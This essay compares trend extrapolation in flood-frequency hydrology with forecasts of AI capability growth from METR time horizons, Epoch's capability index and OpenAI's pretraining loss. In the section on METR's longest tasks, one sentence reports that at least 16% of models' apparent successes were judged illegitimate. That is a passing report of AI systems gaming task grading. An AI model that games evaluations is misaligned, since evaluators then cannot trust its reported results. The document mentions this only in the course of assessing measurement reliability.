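Engineers in rich countries designed water systems on the assumption that rivers fluctuate within unchanging limits. In *Stationarity is dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable and that stationarity "should no longer serve as a central, default assumption" in planning. They had no replacement, and in 2015 they said that nobody had found one yet.

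Hydrologists had already spent decades adjusting their estimates for dams, drainage and growing cities. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argue that climate change is a different kind of problem. Engineers can project the effect of a new suburb with methods they have checked on other rivers, but climate change affects all rivers at once, so they have no independent case on which to check their methods.

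Flood records gave the 2008 argument less support than one might expect. Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018), the last of whom was a co-author of Milly's 2008 paper, wrote that extreme rainfall had increased but that this did not appear to have produced larger floods. A long list of studies had found little or no evidence that floods had increased, and some had found more decreases than increases. Heavier rain does not necessarily produce a larger flood, because the flow also depends on how dry the ground was and how much snow was melting.

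Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, objected that a model with changing parameters has more numbers to estimate, so engineers should use it only if the reduction in bias is worth the higher variance. They also required a reason for the change that will apply in the future and that engineers can write as a function of time, such as known growth in the paved share of the land. Without one, they argued, engineers can forecast only by assuming stationarity.

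They support this with an example in which the average itself varies at random from year to year. If the flows have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their average, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.15, the flows overall have a constant standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25. The varying average makes the flows more variable, but their distribution doesn't change over time. This is correct if the average varies around a fixed value, but not if it follows a random walk, like trend inflation in Stock and Watson's model. In that case, a constant distribution would understate the risk late in a levee's life.

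Some critics of Milly and colleagues suggested keeping stationary models but allowing for more uncertainty about the future. Milly and colleagues reply that this already abandons strict stationarity, because a distribution that is wider in the future than in the past has changed. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as stationary. Both sides agree that any model needs some constant part and that past data remain essential.

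Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, re-examined three published examples: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals and considered how much the results depended on the choice of model. A trend model has to hold for the whole life of a structure, so they want evidence of a well-defined physical mechanism and evidence beyond the river's own flow record. If the analyst picks the shape of the trend only because it fits, that choice adds another source of error. A straight line through falling flows, for example, will eventually predict a negative flood. When fit is the only reason for the trend's shape, they recommend a stationary model with error bands that allow for persistence, the tendency of wet years to follow wet years.

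Persistence can make a river with constant parameters appear to have a trend. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, a trend test at the 5% level that treats the years as independent finds a false trend about 15% of the time in a long record. Milly and colleagues accept this but worry more about missing a real trend. If m rises steadily by 0.27s over 50 years, enough to double the chance of the 1% flood, the test would detect the rise only about 9% of the time, even with independent years.

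### Testing the models on 1,250 US rivers

Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested the competing models on 1,250 US records of yearly maximum flows. They estimated the parameters of the log-Pearson distribution from the first half of each record and used the second half to evaluate three forecasts:

- The *stationary* forecast uses constant parameters estimated from the whole first half.
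- The *extrapolated* forecast fits a trend to the parameters in the first half and continues it through the second.
- The *updated stationary* forecast fits the same trend but then holds the parameters at their values at the end of the first half.

The updated stationary forecast is like forecasting inflation from its latest level, except that the fitted trend smooths out some of the noise in the last few years of data.

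The stationary forecasts did best overall, and the extrapolated ones were rarely preferred. But where people had physically changed the watershed (the land that drains into the river) during the first half in a way that affected flows, the updated stationary forecast was strongly preferred to both of the others. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current risk in those watersheds. An engineer could in principle have applied this rule at the time, since it depends on changes that had already happened.

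The results are weaker evidence about the 100-year flood. A river with a constant 1% chance of such a flood each year has a 61% chance of having none in 50 years, so the second halves of the records consist mostly of ordinary yearly maxima. A model can forecast those well and still be wrong about the rarest floods. Neighbouring rivers also flood together, so the 1,250 records provide less evidence than 1,250 independent ones would.

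In *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models*, Luke, Sanders and colleagues (2015) reported preliminary results from a larger set of 1,548 records, which favored the trending model more than the 2017 results did. The constant model did better in about 70% of the records with a trend, but the trending model was always preferred when such a record was more than 55 years long. The trending model also did markedly better when they identified changing rivers from the runoff coefficient, the share of rainfall that reaches the river, than when they looked for trends in the peak flows. This supports Serinaldi and Kilsby's demand for evidence from outside the flow record. The finding about 55 years is harder to reconcile with the 2017 paper, in which extrapolation rarely did best.

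### Why a model that allows for change can forecast worse

Extrapolation multiplies the error in an estimated slope. With n independent years of data, the slope of a fitted straight line has a standard error of

s × √(12/(n³ − n))

per year. For n = 50 this is 0.0098s, which sounds negligible. But the line pivots around the middle of the record, and the last year of the next half-century is 74.5 years away from there. The forecast of the average for that year has a standard error of 0.74s, compared with 0.14s for a plain average of the 50 years if nothing is changing.

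The next table applies the three forecasts to the average m, using 50 years of data to forecast the following 50. It gives the expected squared error of the estimated average over the later period, in units of s². The rise is how much the true average increases per 50 years.

| True rise per 50 years | After the estimation data end | Stationary | Extrapolated | Updated stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
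| None | No change | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5s | Rise stops | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.5s | Rise continues | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 1.0s | Rise stops | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 1.0s | Rise continues | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Extrapolation is clearly best only if the trend is both large and lasting. If the trend continues, extrapolation beats the stationary forecast when the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate, which is the same threshold as for a predictor of stock returns. At that threshold, the rise is about 0.5s in 50 years, enough to more than triple the yearly chance of the old 100-year flood. A smaller rise can be real and dangerous, but a forecaster who estimates it from the record will usually do worse than one who assumes it is zero.

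If flood levels stop rising, the updated stationary forecast does as well as or better than the others, which plausibly explains its success in watersheds that people had altered. Paving the land around a city raises flood levels, but eventually there is no more land to pave. The parameters then stay near their latest values.

Cutting a long record in half raises the standard error of the average by a factor of 1.4 and that of a trend's slope by a factor of 2.8. Luke and colleagues had to estimate their trends from half of each record, which put their trending models at a disadvantage compared with those an engineer could fit to the full record. But many engineers also have short records and want to forecast at least as far ahead.

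A few floods can also determine the slope of a fitted trend. In a 50-year record, a flood whose logarithm is 3s above average raises the estimated average by 0.06s, regardless of when it happens. If a trend is fitted, a flood in the middle of the record raises the average extrapolated to 50 years after the record ends by about the same amount, but a flood in the last year raises it by 0.59s. People tend to ask for a new flood study just after a big flood, so the last years of the record may well be unusual. *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments* (Shin, Shin and Park, 2025) notes that the standard way to fit models with trends is often too sensitive to large values near the end of a record. Less sensitive methods exist, but one of them performs worse than a stationary model when the spread of the data increases over time.

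Overestimates and underestimates of the 100-year flood do not cancel out in the flood risk, because a levee that is too low adds more risk than one that is too high by the same amount removes. Suppose that nothing has changed and the engineer knows s exactly, but sets a levee's height from the 100-year flood extrapolated to the fiftieth year ahead. Averaged over all the records that chance could have produced, the probability of a flood exceeding that height in that year is 3.1%, rather than the intended 1%. If the engineer uses the plain average instead, the probability is just over 1%.

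Engineers can still allow for a trend that they expect on physical grounds. Milly and colleagues want to estimate the effect of climate change by combining river records with climate theory, models and expert judgement. A slope from outside the record gives a better forecast than assuming no trend if its error is smaller than the true slope. If m is rising by 0.27s per 50 years, any assumed rise between zero and 0.54s is better than assuming none. Campbell and Thompson's fixed slope of 1 improved forecasts of stock returns in much the same way. But a slope with the wrong sign, or more than twice the true slope, makes the forecast worse, and Montanari and Koutsoyiannis doubt that climate projections are reliable enough to rule this out for a particular river. The evidence from Luke and colleagues doesn't settle that question, because they tested trends extrapolated from the records and not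 climate projections.

### Current US practice

Constant parameters are still the standard assumption for US flood estimates, but federal scientists are trying out adjustments. In its study of the north-central states, for example, USGS used regression to estimate floods without this assumption.

A simpler adjustment is to split the record at a break. Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, studied 84 US gauges with more than 100 years of data each, including 18 on rivers that people had hardly altered. Where a test found a significant break, they fitted separate distributions before and after it. Whether this improved the estimates depended on the region and on how much people had altered the river. They located the breaks using the complete records, so the results rely on data that a forecaster would not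 have had at the time. Splitting also makes estimates of rare floods less precise, because each segment has fewer years of data. Using 50 years of data instead of 100 raises the standard error of the 100-year flood estimate from 0.19s to 0.27s.

The move away from assuming a constant risk is further along for rainfall than for river floods. Engineers size storm drains and culverts using tables of extreme rainfall from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes that the chance of a given downpour does not change over time. NOAA is replacing it with Atlas 15, which drops that assumption. Volume 1 will estimate current rainfall risk, accounting for trends in past observations. Volume 2 will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project the risk up to 2100 under different carbon emissions scenarios. The approach in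 Volume 1 is similar to the updated stationary model, while Volume 2 takes its future trend from physics instead of extending a line through the data.

The new atlas is late. Preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states were originally due in 2025, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, which also reports that the Trump administration paused the contracts for about a month that year. NOAA then aimed for early 2026, but by May of that year its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) gave September as the expected date. Atlas 14 remains the standard until NOAA publishes the final version of the new atlas.

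The same progress report gives an example of how much an estimate of extremes can depend on one number. While revising Atlas 14 for the East Coast, NOAA staff compared the digital record for Murfreesboro, North Carolina, with the original handwritten form. The observer had measured 11.10 inches of rain on 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but the digital record listed 1.10 inches.

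## The rate of AI progress and which years to extrapolate from

A forecaster who expects AI models to keep improving at their past pace needs a measure of ability and an estimate of how fast it has grown. That growth rate is the parameter, and errors in it compound over the forecast period. The measures that people extrapolate start in 2019 or later, and most rose faster in the second half of their records.

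The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### From task results to a doubling time

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do software tasks and records how long they take, or has experts estimate the time. AI models then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve for each model, which has the form

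probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

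METR then takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b, so a constant b means exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola.

The table gives METR's estimates for three periods. The first and last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The middle one, METR's fit as of October 2026, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

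| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 13-fold (10–23) |
| Since 2023 | 129 days (104–158) | 51-fold (25–130) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in 24 months, and if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach tasks of about three working weeks at the slower rate and more than four working months at the faster one.

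METR computes its intervals by resampling the tasks and repeated runs while keeping the same models. The intervals therefore show how much the estimate might change with different tasks, but not whether all the models lie on one trend. Sevilla's bootstrap likewise could not show whether the yes-rate on Metaculus had changed.

### How the tasks affect the trend

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models. The estimate for the whole record stayed at 196 days, probably because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are so much older than the other models that they largely determine the slope.

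Recent models' time horizons depend on the longest tasks, which are also the least reliable. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks that long to be illegitimate. METR (2026) explained that an error in the curve fitting had also inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Correcting it in March reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

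Many such errors affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR overestimates every human time by 50%, every horizon is 50% too long, but the doubling time is unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would be wrong if the percentage error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired better programmers for harder tasks. The public data are not sufficient to test for this.

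A more serious problem for the trend is that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. The trend seemed to speed up at about the same time, so part of the acceleration may come from the tasks. But the horizon also grew quickly after that, from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in just under a year, doubling about every 100 days.

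METR's present tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success is a matter of judgement; for instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A growth rate measured on tasks that a computer can mark may not apply to other work.

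### Epoch AI's test for a change of slope

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fitted two straight lines to the best score at each date, using models released from December 2021 to November 2025. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15. With the same method, the break in METR's time horizon was in October 2024, and growth was 40% faster afterwards. Epoch warns that index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

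Epoch connects the change with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the reinforcement learning that developers use to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the index and one month before the break in the time horizon. The break dates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out this explanation. Epoch also chose both dates because they fitted the data best, so the evidence for a break has to be stronger to count as statistically significant.

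Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a stricter test, which compares curves by how well they forecast instead of how well they fit. Epoch used four measures: its own index, METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to an expanding window of data and scored each on how well it predicted the results of models released in the following six months. The curves included a single straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that get steeper over time.

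A single line from 2023 onwards forecast worse than the accelerating alternatives on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch repeated the test with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, and checked whether dropping any one observation would change which curve forecast best. Its conclusion that progress had accelerated held up, but several curves forecast about equally well, so the test could not determine the current growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, the single line forecast best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

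The test involves some hindsight. Its forecasts start in 2024, before anyone outside the companies knew there would be a separate class of reasoning models, so a forecaster at the time would not have thought of fitting two lines. Epoch also calculated the difficulty of each mathematics question from all the models' answers, including those of later ones. The comparison is still much better evidence for a break than merely showing that one fits the whole record.

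In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the slope since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of 137 would have reached about 167 by November, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of it.

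A single score is uncertain by about three or four points either way, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a few days later, so measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But a couple of models at the end of the record are too few to show that the slope has changed again. The index had also changed, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new benchmarks for it in July.

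### A later break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. The *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures for this measure and proposed that developers use it to agree on limits to the pace of progress.

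In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed data for METR on the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Their best fit with two straight lines has a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, the loss fell further in the nine months after the break, by 0.12, than in the more than three years before it.

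Fitting two lines that meet at an unknown date takes four parameters, which is a lot for 13 models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR says that the speed-up could be anywhere from four to ten times, depending on the fit. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI began splitting text into pieces differently with GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If the new pieces are longer and therefore harder to predict, the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration.

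The break could also be a one-off. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. Delaying improvements and then releasing them together would make the early slope too low and the later slope too high, so the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a year, might be a better forecast than either. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and its loss had not been as flat beforehand.

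Neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Three METR researchers suggest that the index depends on both the loss and how well a model uses a long answer to work things out. That ability could have driven the index in 2024–25 while the loss hardly moved. A forecaster therefore can't apply the growth rate of one measure to the other.

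### A temporary catch-up or compounding growth

The statistical case for using all the years of data is that recent trends depend on very few models. METR's revised estimates include only 11 that set a record. As with river floods, a slope estimated from fewer years is much less precise, and people chose 2023 or 2024 as the starting point after seeing the faster growth.

There is also reason to expect the old rate to return. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power before 2024, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. That pace can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. The time horizon would then have made a one-time gain, and it would resume growing at roughly its earlier rate from a higher level.

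Those who prefer recent years reply that developers no longer train models as they did in 2019–2023, so an average over that period and the years since describes neither. They also think that AI now speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

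Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the rate of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in computing power, which is not speeding up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the amount of research work must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. If better models speed up research further, extrapolating even from the slope since 2024 will underestimate progress in the coming years.

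The same data have a less dramatic explanation. In a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) points out that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index was an acceleration at OpenAI, which was then ahead. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart for Anthropic and found that a jump with the company's Mythos model, which would not recur every year, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well.

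Over the next two years, growth should slow if reinforcement learning was catching up, stay near its recent rate if the new training methods permanently changed the slope, and keep accelerating if AI is speeding up AI research. A rolling-window estimate would track any of these outcomes, but only after the change had shown up in several new models.

### How the 2025 extrapolations did

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, though it noted that they might have doubled every three to five months since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days for the longer record and 135 days for 2025 alone. The table extends these trends from the best model of the time to 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimates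 at 12 hours. The last column uses METR's revised estimate for the starting model, which forecasters did not have in 2025.

| Starting model | Doubling time | Forecast, figures of the time | Forecast, revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 7 months | 2.9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 months | 6.7 hours | 7.2 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 210 days | 4.2 hours | 6.5 hours |
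| GPT-5, August 2025 | 135 days | 5.8 hours | 9.1 hours |

All four forecasts were too low, but those based on trends from recent years were closer. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until April 2027. Much of the error in the forecasts extrapolated from GPT-5 came from the starting value, which METR later raised by more than half. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both recent-trend forecasts but neither long-run forecast, using the figures available at the time.

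These four forecasts are all checked against the same outcome, so they are closer to one test than to four. An earlier check avoids the change of tasks by using only the original set, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. Extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seven-month trend gave 2.3 hours for that date and the four-month trend gave 4.4 hours.

Epoch's index shows much the same pattern. The best score in November 2025 was 154. Extrapolating a year ahead gave 162 with the old slope of 8 points a year, 165 with the average slope over the whole period (about 11), and 169 with the recent slope of 15. The actual best score a year later was 174, though on a revised version of the index.

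Mixing the two rates did not help much either. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend, starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR later estimated that other models were likely at 16 hours or more, but its tasks are too short to measure how much more, so nobody can score her forecast precisely.

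Forecasts that assumed accelerating growth could be too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, projected faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon at 80% reliability. A reader in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the projection reached four hours by the end of 2025, although GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. METR's later estimate of three to four hours for 2026 models suggests that the projection was too early by months rather than years.

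A trend that holds on a benchmark also may not hold for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, horizons on real work would be shorter but would double just as fast. However, Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference persists, the rate for real work will have to be estimated separately.
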